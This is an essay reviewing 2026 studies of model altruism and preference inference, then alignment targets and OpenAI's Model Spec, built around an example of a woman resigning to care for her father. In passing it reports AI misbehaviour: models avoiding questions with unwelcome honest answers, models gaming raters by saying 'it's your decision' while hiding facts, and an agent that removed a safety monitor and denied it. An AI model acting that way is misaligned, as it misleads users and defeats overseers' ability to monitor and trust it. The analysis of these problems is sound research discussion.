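The examples supported both explanations equally, so the models made no logical error. Any observer would need some assumption about what people care about to choose between the explanations, and the models' assumption favoured style. Ashkinaze and colleagues did not give people the same test. Their human participants predicted the user's choice 91 percent of the time, but only after learning which value the user preferred. Models also did well in similar checks when the researchers told them the values. This suggests that the models could recognise a named value but had trouble inferring it from choices.

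The benchmark is therefore evidence that these models were poor at predicting people's choices from their reasons, in a deliberately hard case. It is weak evidence about sacrifice, since the users were only choosing software. All nine models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the 30 percent figure may not hold for newer ones.

### Sharing more equally than people do

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, studied ten models that anyone can download. In its version of the dictator game, the other player could refuse the offer, but the divider then kept the whole pot. A model that maximised only its own money would therefore offer nothing. Most models offered close to half, whatever the size of the pot. The main exceptions were Google's Gemma 3, which offered nothing every time, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which mostly offered very little.

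The researchers fitted a version of Fehr and Schmidt's formula for inequality aversion. This table shows their estimates of the formula's two weights, converted from logarithms. It leaves out Gemma 3, whose offers never varied.

| Model | Weight on being ahead | Weight on being behind |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 2.0 | 1.9 |
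| Mistral v0.3 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Phi 4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.2 | 3.3 |

Cook and colleagues put both weights at between 0.4 and 0.5 for people, so every model in the table except Maverick has at least three times the human weight on being ahead. But the exact sizes mean less than they seem to. Once this weight passes one half, an equal split is the best choice, so how far the estimate exceeds one half depends on how the remaining offers vary around an equal split. Fehr and Schmidt also ruled out weights above 1 on being ahead, which would mean destroying one's own money to shrink a lead, and the models had no chance to do that.

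The offers also depended on the wording. Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 1 percent of the pot when asked to advise the divider, and 16 percent when addressed as the divider. It offered 44 percent when the prompt described the game from the outside and then gave it the divider's role. In another version, a currency trader could offer a buyer a discount, and would sell at the full market price if the buyer refused. The payoffs had the same structure, but offers generally moved towards zero, and both Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero.

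A person might do the same. Someone who splits a windfall with a stranger may still charge him full price for her car an hour later, because people expect different things from a sale. The models' explanations are harder to defend. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40 percent partly by saying that people commonly accept offers of about that size. That is a good reason in the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but in this game Phi 4 would have kept the whole pot if the offer had been refused. Cook and colleagues think the currency version worked partly because it steered the models away from what they had learned from academic writing about such games. Their study shows that most of these models behave generously in a familiar game, but it gives little sign that they have learned the reason to be generous.

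Ratings may help explain why the models share so equally. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes an equal split as the social norm in the dictator game, but human dictators give much less on average. Dictators lose money by following the norm, but raters can approve of an equal split without giving up any money. Cook and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback pushes models towards socially desirable answers.

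A model that gives away half of an imaginary pot also loses nothing comparable to what a person loses by giving away real money. It has no rent to pay, and even if models could have welfare, imaginary dollars would not add to it. Its offer is therefore more like a rater's approval than like Ana's gift, and none of these games shows a model making a sacrifice.

### Causes of giving inside a model

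In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked inside Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, for the causes of its giving. In the dictator game, the model gave away 46 percent of the money on average, compared with about 28 percent for people. The researchers told it to be generous or selfish and recorded which features of its internal activity differed between the two conditions. They then used a neutral prompt and pushed those features in one direction or the other.

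Pushing the model towards generosity made it share more, and the same adjustment worked in other games. In the trust game, an investor hands over money that then grows, and relies on the other player to return some of it. The model normally invested 16 percent of its money, but it invested 43 percent when the researchers pushed it towards generosity and 3 percent when they pushed it the other way. The adjustment had almost no effect on three reasoning puzzles that also needed numerical answers.

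So the model's giving in different games has a partly shared cause, and isn't just a separate memorised response to each game. Some of the features made words such as "split" and "equal" more likely, but the model could tend towards equal shares because of a norm, concern for the recipient or imitation of text in which people share.

Models also reproduce some of the variation in people's giving. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), reasoning models gave more when researchers induced sadness, as people do, while the effect on other models was weaker and less consistent. A model can therefore help predict whether a change will make people more or less generous, even if it overestimates how generous they are.

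### Training a model to be selfish or Kantian

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tried to give a model a motive they had chosen. They started with GPT-4o, which cooperated far more than people do. In a prisoner's dilemma where the second player sees the first player's move, it cooperated 97 percent of the time when moving first and 98 percent in reply to cooperation, compared with 30 and 31 percent for people. People cooperated more when cooperation earned them more, but GPT-4o hardly responded to the payoffs.

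The researchers asked GPT-4o how often other players would cooperate as first movers, without saying whether those players were people. Its average answer was 53 percent, which matched neither people's behaviour nor its own. In a companion piece, *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, Chen, Hansen and Lu call such models "nice but naïve". Not all language models are nice, since two small reasoning models from OpenAI, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated in the dilemma.

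Lu and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-4o to follow explicit utility functions. One function counts only the player's own expected payoff. The other, based on work by the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, adds a question inspired by Immanuel Kant: what if everyone acted as I do? Write $\pi(x, y)$ for a player's expected payoff when she follows strategy $x$ and expects others to follow $y$. Both functions then have the form

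$$U = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(x, y) + \kappa\,\pi(x, x),$$

where $\kappa$ (kappa) is 0 for the self-interested version and 0.5 for the Kantian one.

Suppose two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 65 points if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 90 and the other gets 10. A player who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the other will cooperate expects 26.5 points from cooperating and 44.5 from defecting, so if she is self-interested, she defects. If everyone did as she does, she would get 65 points by cooperating and 25 by defecting. A Kantian player who gives the two calculations equal weight scores cooperating at 45.75 and defecting at 34.75, so she cooperates.

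This is a thin version of duty. It includes no promises or obligations to anyone, and it counts only the player's own points, in the actual game and in an imagined one.

The researchers generated 400 worked examples for each version, all based on the sequential prisoner's dilemma, and trained GPT-4o to reproduce the reasoning and the answer. Afterwards the self-interested version never cooperated when moving second, while the Kantian version answered cooperation with cooperation 89 percent of the time. To compare the versions, Lu and colleagues estimated $\kappa$ and the dislike of being ahead from their choices:

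| Player | Weight on being ahead | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Self-interested version | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Kantian version | 0.44 | 0.41 |

If the training had worked perfectly, neither version would have disliked being ahead, and $\kappa$ would have been 0 for the self-interested version and 0.5 for the Kantian one. The Kantian version's $\kappa$ came fairly close to its target, but the self-interested version's $\kappa$ rose when it should have fallen.

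#### Car dilemmas

Lu and colleagues then tried the models on dilemmas about self-driving cars. When a car had to kill either its one passenger or ten pedestrians, all three models always called it moral to sacrifice the passenger. Between 74 and 79 percent of people agreed.

The models differed more when the researchers asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, their willingness to buy a car programmed to save the most lives. The self-interested version averaged 20 when the imagined fellow passenger was a family member and 88 when it was a coworker. The Kantian version's averages were nearly the same, at 66 and 67, as one might expect from an impartial rule. People averaged roughly 27 and 37, and were more willing to buy a car that protected its passengers.

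Lu and colleagues interpret the first pair of numbers as self-interest, but a utility function based only on one's own payoff gives no reason to protect a relative more than a colleague. The self-interested version also expressed almost no interest in a car that protects its passengers, though a selfish passenger should want one. Its answers probably reflect what GPT-4o had already learned about families and morality as much as they reflect the utility function.

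#### Pricing games

In another test, two copies of a model repeatedly set prices for competing products. The competitive price was 1.47, and a monopolist would have charged 1.93. When the prompt stressed long-run profit, all three models charged more than the competitive price, with GPT-4o charging the most and the Kantian version the least. When the prompt encouraged undercutting, the Kantian version went below the competitive price, the self-interested version stayed near it, and GPT-4o stayed above it. Each pairing and prompt had only three runs. These results also differ from Chen and colleagues' account, in which the self-interested version settles at the monopoly price when told to protect profits.

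GPT-4o's niceness harms customers here, because cooperating with a rival means overcharging them. The Kantian version's low prices are harder to explain. A seller who considers what she would earn if every seller charged the same price should choose the monopoly price, at which the two sellers together earn about 50% more than at the competitive price. The formula doesn't include customers, so the low prices don't follow from the rule the researchers taught. The training may have strengthened a broader pattern of moral behaviour learned from human text, or three runs may be too few to rely on. Lu and colleagues have shown that a small amount of training can change how generously a model behaves, but not that the model follows the reasoning in the formula.

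### Do models' choices fit together?

Models' choices often fit a single ranking when the format stays the same. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5, to choose between pairs of outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies. The utility rankings they fitted for each model and topic correctly predicted, on average, 94 percent of the choices set aside for testing.

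In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) studied how twelve models choose between investments. The models rejected options that were plainly worse than others, but their preferences shifted between versions of the prompt. They also violated the principle that adding or removing a third option should not change the relative odds of choosing the other two.

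In most such studies, the model's choice has no consequences, but *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) required 20 models to start work on whichever task they picked. More capable models had fewer circular preferences, although the link was weaker when the analysis excluded models that strongly favoured options in a particular position.

Two of the patterns Wang and colleagues found bear on duty. All 20 models tended to avoid questions that asked for an ethical judgement and questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. The fitted scores imply that, given two otherwise similar questions, a model would choose the one with an unwelcome answer only about one time in seven. A good friend sometimes has a duty to answer such questions. The researchers suspect that ratings cause this avoidance, because raters tend to reward pleasant answers and a model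 that picks another question avoids both flattering the user and telling the truth.

### What models say about their values

Sen thought that evidence of commitment had to come partly from talking to people. Talking to models gives less reliable evidence. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) had four models diagnose patients or defer the decision. From these choices, they estimated how heavily each model weighed missed illnesses, false alarms and deferrals. They also asked each model how heavily it weighed them.

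The stated weights implied the model's actual decision in only 24 to 58 percent of cases. The estimated weights did so in 61 to 82 percent, though they were estimated from those same decisions. Telling the models which weights to use helped only partly. GPT-5 with high reasoning still moved in the wrong direction in one of eight settings. *Mind the Gap* (2026) argues that the gap between stated and revealed preferences also depends on how researchers elicit them. A model's explanation of why it shared is therefore weak evidence of what caused it to share.

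A model's choices in standard tests of altruism may not show how it will behave elsewhere. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave models 15 established tests of how they weigh their own payoff, other people's payoffs, inequality and the environment. The models then played three games in which these concerns conflict, including one where they decided how much to take from a shared resource. The preferences estimated from the tests did not consistently predict how the models played.

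Preferences estimated from one game partly predicted how the models played the others, so their play was not arbitrary. But Abels and colleagues note that cooperation can have several sources, including concern for the other player, hope of getting something back and a wrong guess about what the other player will do. A model that shares equally in a dictator game may therefore still take too much when several players draw on the same supply.

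### What could a model give up?

Zhou and Ackerman also tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly and, according to Wang and colleagues, found no reliable effect. We would doubt a person who said she cared about famine relief but did no more for it than for a cause she disliked. *Value Leakage* (2026), however, found that when a task earned a donation, how long models persisted depended on who would receive it.

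Doing tedious work may be the closest a model can come to making a sacrifice. Wang and colleagues let models choose between a short and a long version of the same job. The models were more likely to choose the short version if the job was tedious, such as sorting words, than if it was creative, such as inventing metaphors, and this difference was larger in more capable models. Researchers could look for something like sacrifice by offering a long, tedious task that helps somebody and a short, creative one that helps nobody. A model that chose the tedious task would be giving up the kind of work it usually picks. Whether it would lose anything by doing so depends on whether models have welfare, and Wang and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences.

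## What could an AI be aimed at instead of inferred preferences?

Suppose Ana is an engineer who loves her job and will probably never get another like it. Her father has had a stroke and can no longer live alone. She asks an AI assistant to email her resignation so that she can move back to her home town and look after him. What the assistant should do depends on the target its designers have given it.

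Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six possible targets:

| Target | What the AI does | What that might mean for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | It sends a one-line resignation at once |
| Expressed intentions | What she means | It checks her notice period and writes a courteous letter |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | It notes 15 years of late nights at work and urges her to stay |
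| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | It works out what she would choose if she knew about unpaid leave and her father's likely recovery |
| Interests | What is objectively best for her | It tries to protect her income, health and friendships |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines this | It helps her do right by her father, within moral limits |

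Hardly anyone wants an AI to follow instructions literally. King Midas got exactly what he asked for when everything he touched turned to gold. Gabriel thinks researchers are right to work on the gap between what people say and what they mean, but adds that intentions can themselves be misinformed. For example, Ana may intend to resign only because she doesn't know that her employer offers a year's unpaid leave.

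Data on revealed preferences are available, and a system that has learned from them can react quickly when nobody is there to instruct it. But behaviour shows what people prefer only in situations they have faced. Ana's father has never had a stroke before, so her 15 years of late nights are weak evidence of what she wants now. Gabriel also asks why revealed preferences should have any authority over what an AI does, and gives three reasons for doubt. People prefer things that harm them, for example because of addiction. They have preferences about how other people should live, as Ana's brother might about whether he or Ana should stay at home. And they adapt their preferences to their circumstances, so someone who has had few opportunities may want less than she is entitled to.

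The first reason applies to Ana as well as the addict, so a designer who filters out harmful preferences will filter out self-sacrifice too. Informed preferences are a better target here, because Ana might know everything relevant and still resign. Gabriel objects that someone with full information and good reasoning could still have any aim, including self-harm, but this is partly an advantage for a designer who wants to leave room for self-sacrifice.

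Of the possible targets, interests conflict most directly with choices against self-interest. Gabriel proposes, as a rough boundary, that AI should not harm human interests. Read strictly, this would stop an assistant from sending Ana's letter or helping a kidney donor book the operation, since a sacrifice may leave someone worse off even if she wants to make it. The boundary is more plausible if it limits what an AI does to people without their consent and leaves them free to accept most losses themselves.

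Gabriel prefers values as the target because designers can then combine the other targets. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for example, leaves people free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else. An assistant that followed it could help Ana resign but could not help her brother trick her into resigning. It is hard to decide which values to use and who should choose them. Gabriel sees the task as finding principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, which does not require identifying the true moral theory first.

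### Asking Ana

Researchers who favour learning preferences can answer many of these objections. In Stuart Russell's proposal, the machine stays uncertain about what people want, treats their behaviour as evidence, and can also ask them, so it need not settle on one guess about Ana.

Let $U$ be how much better resigning is than staying by Ana's own standards, including her concern for her father. Sending the letter is worth $U$, and not sending it is worth zero. If asking her costs $c$ in time and annoyance, and she answers correctly, the assistant should ask when

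$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - c \;>\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0).$$

Suppose the assistant puts an 80 percent chance on resigning being worth 10 to Ana and a 20 percent chance on its being a mistake, worth −30. Sending the letter at once is worth $8 - 6 = 2$ on average. If asking her first reduces the value by 1, then asking is worth $8 - 1 = 7$ on average, because Ana will stop the assistant if resigning would be a mistake.

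This approach does not assume that Ana is selfish, since her father's welfare can count for as much in $U$ as she likes. It also does not depend on a record of earlier strokes, and the assistant can tell her about unpaid leave before it asks.

But the assistant asks only if it is unsure enough about whether resigning is better for Ana. If its designers let it consider only selfish motives, it may put the chance that resigning is better for her at 1 percent. Asking is then worth $0.1 - 1 = -0.9$, so the assistant, confident in its misreading of her, neither sends the letter nor asks her about it.

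The answers also have to be informative. Suppose Ana's family brought her up to believe that a daughter's career doesn't matter. She may say yes even if she would come to see resigning as a terrible mistake. If everyone in her position said yes, asking would be worth only $8 - 6 - 1 = 1$, so under the formula it would be better to send the letter without asking, even though this is the case where a good friend would most want to talk to her.

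A system also needs to know what to ask. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that there are infinitely many possible comparisons and that choosing among them requires some idea of what values are. An interviewer who wants to find out whether someone has integrity has to ask about things like keeping promises under pressure, and only somebody who already understands integrity would know to ask that. To find out whether Ana is acting from loyalty, the assistant might ask whether she would still go if her brother could care for their father equally well, a question that a list of her preferences among jobs and towns would not suggest.

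Finally, the formula assumes that $U$ already exists before anyone asks. If this is a hard choice in Ruth Chang's sense, Ana may be deciding what to commit herself to when she answers, rather than reporting a preference she already had.

### What would a good assistant do?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the four theses of preferentism and propose that an AI system should follow standards that suit its social role. They think reward learning works for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values against each other, such as price against convenience when choosing a flight. They think it works poorly for a general-purpose assistant, because people's preferences change and conflict across contexts. In their view, such an assistant should instead aim at the ideal of a good assistant.

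In Ana's case, that ideal might resemble what we expect from an experienced human secretary. He would mention unpaid leave if she seemed not to know about it. He might ask whether she wanted to sleep on her decision. If she still wanted to resign, he would write her a good letter, and he would not ring her brother without telling her.

An AI in a different role should follow different standards. Her employer's personnel system should explain Ana's options accurately and process her resignation, without advising her on what she owes her father. If she then asked her bank's assistant to transfer most of her savings to pay for his care, it should check that nobody is defrauding or threatening her. A pensions adviser should tell her how much less she will have at 70. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want many AI systems with different standards instead of one system that serves humanity's combined preferences.

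This proposal is attractive mainly because it requires less knowledge of Ana's motives. A secretary can treat her well without knowing whether she is going out of love or duty, or how many dollars of her own welfare she would give up to add one dollar to her father's. He still needs to know some of what she wants, such as when she hopes to leave and whether she would like a reference. But he uses her preferences to do his job and does not try to maximise their satisfaction.

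Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want everyone with a stake in a standard to negotiate and agree on it. Ana's employer and her brother would help agree on how assistants should handle requests like hers, but they would have no veto over her resignation. One candidate standard is that an assistant should mention important alternatives before doing something hard to undo. Employers, carers and sick parents could probably all accept this. Ana could reasonably reject a rule that let her employer pay the assistant to talk her out of leaving.

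Many standards would be much harder to agree on. Some families expect a daughter, but not a son, to give up work for a sick parent. An assistant that followed this norm would help Ana pack and tell her brother to think of his career. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that people often contest such standards, but argue that seeking agreement is still better than averaging preferences, because averaging treats a dispute about what is right as a difference in taste. But people do not bargain as equals. A carer with no savings and no free evenings is unlikely to have much influence over the rules of an assistant made by a large company.

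Preference learning has the same problem, since a company still has to decide whose ratings to collect and what to ask the raters. With written standards, outsiders can at least see what the company chose. It also seems easier to agree on how an assistant should help with a decision than on which decision is right. People who disagree about what daughters owe their fathers might still agree that an assistant should tell daughters and sons the same things about unpaid leave.

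### Recording why people value things

A standard such as "be a good assistant" is very general, so developers often write more detailed principles in ordinary language and rely on the model to interpret them. Edelman and colleagues call this "values-as-text". In one of their examples, a model is told to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. The model might give the answers because that helps the student pass, refuse because that helps the student learn, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. The instruction does not settle how help, learning and honesty relate, so the model may interpret it differently each time. Preference rankings leave out reasons altogether, so Ana's ranking would be the same whether she put her father first out of love or under pressure.

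Edelman and colleagues therefore propose "thick models of value", which restrict what counts as a value or a norm, and how these relate to each other, without dictating which ones people should hold. They compare this to a grammar, which constrains how people build sentences but not what they use them to say. They describe four kinds of restriction, which designers can combine:

- *Subject matter*: a model might accept as values only things that are part of living well, and leave out mere means such as acquiring wealth. Being there when her father is frightened would count, but living near his house would not.
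- *Connection to practice*: a value should come from situations people have really struggled with, and a norm should be one that a community accepts. This would exclude a slogan about family that Ana repeats but has never acted on.
- *Function*: a value should hold up from many points of view, or a norm should be one that people can justify to each other. "Daughters must resign" would have to survive the daughters' objections.
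- *Improvement*: a new value should correct an error or omission in an old one, or explain how two conflicting values fit together. Honesty and tact, for example, can both be parts of respect for the person one is talking to.

The last restriction gives a system some way to distinguish a change of mind from the effects of pressure. If Ana used to think that a good daughter does everything herself, and now thinks that a good daughter also lets her father do what he can, she has changed her mind by correcting an omission. But if she has stopped mentioning her work because her brother sneers whenever she does, she is responding to pressure.

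Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues developed Moral Graph Elicitation, a method for finding out what people value. A language model interviews people about a difficult decision, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks them to reflect on the options. The interviews are meant to identify what the researchers call attentional policies, the things a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice. Asking for preferences instead might produce a ranking that divides people, such as advice to keep the baby over advice to have an abortion, and asking for principles might produce slogans such as "pro-life" and "pro-choice".

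In an interview of this kind, Ana might begin by saying that family comes first. If asked what she would pay attention to while caring for her father, she might mention whether he has a familiar face near him at night, whether he still makes his own decisions, and whether she is starting to resent him. These answers are more useful than knowing that she prefers to resign. A job with free evenings might turn out to suit them both. If her father recovers and wants to cook for himself, her answers imply that she should let him. A system that had learned only that she likes to look after him might suggest more visits instead.

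There is some reason to expect that asking people what they value will work better than inferring it from their choices. The models that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested did much better when the researchers named the value that mattered to someone. But an interviewer can suggest answers to people, and Edelman and colleagues warn that in long conversations it is hard to tell what users would have said themselves from suggestions they merely accepted. A language model with a better theory of value would still pose this risk as an interviewer.

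A duty may also fit badly under some of the restrictions. Suppose Ana goes because she promised her dying mother she would, and expects her own life to be worse for it. A system that recorded only what is part of living well might leave out her main reason. Edelman and colleagues treat norms such as keeping promises separately from values, so a thick model could include her promise, but only if its designers represented obligations separately.

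Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. They point to early work on eliciting values and on adding shared norms to models of games, but nobody has yet shown that an assistant built on a thick model would treat someone like Ana better than an ordinary assistant.

### What developers tell their models to do

As an example of values-as-text, Edelman and colleagues give OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI revised it on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

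Three of the five values are directly relevant to Ana's request. Faithfulness to intent, which OpenAI calls the foundation, means understanding what matters to people and helping them pursue it. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes considering the circumstances of everyone affected and following relevant social and professional norms, which makes the Spec similar to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' role-based standards.

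*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage that comes closest to respecting choices against self-interest. In it, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or more time to think. For example, a user might regret sending an angry email, or recognise that "a choice that seems harder in the moment better serves their deeper commitments". The model can raise such points, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

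According to this passage, the harder option may be right for somebody, but a model can't tell from it which option that is. Ana's deeper commitment may be to her father or to the work she has trained for since she was 18. The model's job is to help her think about it and then do as she asks.

The previous version of the Spec already took this position. OpenAI (2025) compared the model to a conscientious employee who may politely push back when a request seems to be against the user's interests, while respecting "the user's final decisions". The Spec also ruled out going beyond the agreed task, even if that seems best for the user. For example, if a user has a problem with a colleague, the model can offer advice but must not message the colleague on its own initiative. By the same reasoning, it should not contact Ana's brother to arrange a fairer division of the work.

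The new version also limits what a model may do with inferred preferences. As KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) explains, a preference that the model infers from context must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. So the model must not use Ana's 15 years of late nights as a reason to override her request. It also should not turn a request made in one situation into a lasting preference, so it should not expect her to give up her next job as well. Before costly actions, it should state its assumptions or ask. For instance, an agent that pays someone's bills automatically should check with them first if the payee's bank details have changed. The model should also keep private information in the context where it belongs, so it should not mention the stroke in the letter to Ana's employer unless she wants it to.

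These rules give inferred preferences a modest role. They help the model understand a request, and the person who made the request can overrule them. At least as written, the rules address much of Gabriel's objection to revealed preferences.

Mowshowitz describes the constitution Anthropic has written for its model Claude as emphasising character and virtue, whereas the Model Spec consists of principles and rules of action. He thinks the revision has, if anything, widened the contrast, and he regrets that OpenAI removed or reduced passages about kindness and loving humanity when it retired what it called style guidance. Rules about who decides can stop a model from overruling Ana but may not be enough to make it recognise that she is frightened.

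Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and so do not show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. The angry email is an easy case, since almost everyone would advise waiting until morning, but nobody can advise so easily about a father who needs care for the next ten years.

### When respect becomes neglect

Suppose Ana writes at four in the morning. She has barely slept since the stroke, her brother keeps telling her it is her duty, and she says she is no use to anyone otherwise. An assistant that replied "I respect your decision" and sent the letter would be using her autonomy as an excuse to ignore her.

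If supporting agency means strengthening someone's ability to choose, her exhaustion is a reason to slow down. The assistant could save a draft, ask how she is coping, and help her find someone to sit with her father for a night. Whatever she decides about her job, the assistant should take seriously her remark about being no use to anyone. Some sacrifices call for a firmer limit. No assistant should help the father in Overvold's example kill himself for the insurance money, however carefully he has thought about it.

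The opposite mistake is to treat devotion as a sign that something is wrong with the person. If Ana has slept, talked to her employer and made the same request three times in a month, more questions about how she is feeling would insult her. The assistant should consider whether someone is pressuring her, whether she understands the alternatives, and whether she can reverse the decision later. A larger sacrifice justifies more checking, but if she is giving up something like a career, the size of the loss alone should not make the assistant refuse to help.

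A rule can list these considerations, but weighing them at four in the morning takes judgement. The preference learner's uncertainty is useful here too, because an assistant that is unsure whether Ana is choosing freely has a good reason to wait until noon. Waiting will hardly change her notice period, and she may see things differently after some sleep.

### Training still optimises something

Whatever target developers choose, they train models largely by scoring behaviour and adjusting the model to score higher. Gabriel doubts that developers can choose values independently of the training method. Reinforcement learning resembles moral theories that maximise some good, such as utilitarianism. He thinks it will be easier to align AI with these theories than with rights, which forbid certain acts however much good those acts would do. He considered constrained optimisation the most promising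 way to build in such limits, but designers must specify the limits fully in advance, and even then the system tends to respect them only approximately.

Optimising less hard might help. Gabriel mentions "quantilizers", an idea from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which make a system indifferent among a top tier of good outcomes, so it does not push for the single best one. This would reduce the risk of extreme plans, but it would not specify what the system should respect. If the scoring favoured keeping people in well-paid jobs, most of the top tier would still be ways to talk Ana out of leaving.

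Role-based standards are also open to gaming. If raters give high scores to answers that respect the user's agency, a model might learn to end every answer with "it's your decision" while mentioning only the facts that favour staying. Raters who see the phrase might not notice which facts are missing.

A model produced by optimisation will not necessarily try to optimise Ana's life. Medical schools select students by their marks, and most of those students become doctors who care about more than marks. But marks alone do not show which students will, and a developer can't tell from high scores whether a model has learned to respect people's choices or only to sound as if it does. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and is testing new training methods to teach the values. A week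 before the revision, the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

Developers can check for some of these failures by changing one detail of a request at a time. They could give a model Ana's message and then the same message from a son, or from an engineer who is resigning to sail around the world. If the model mentions unpaid leave to the son and the sailor but not to the daughter, it is treating her sacrifice as expected.
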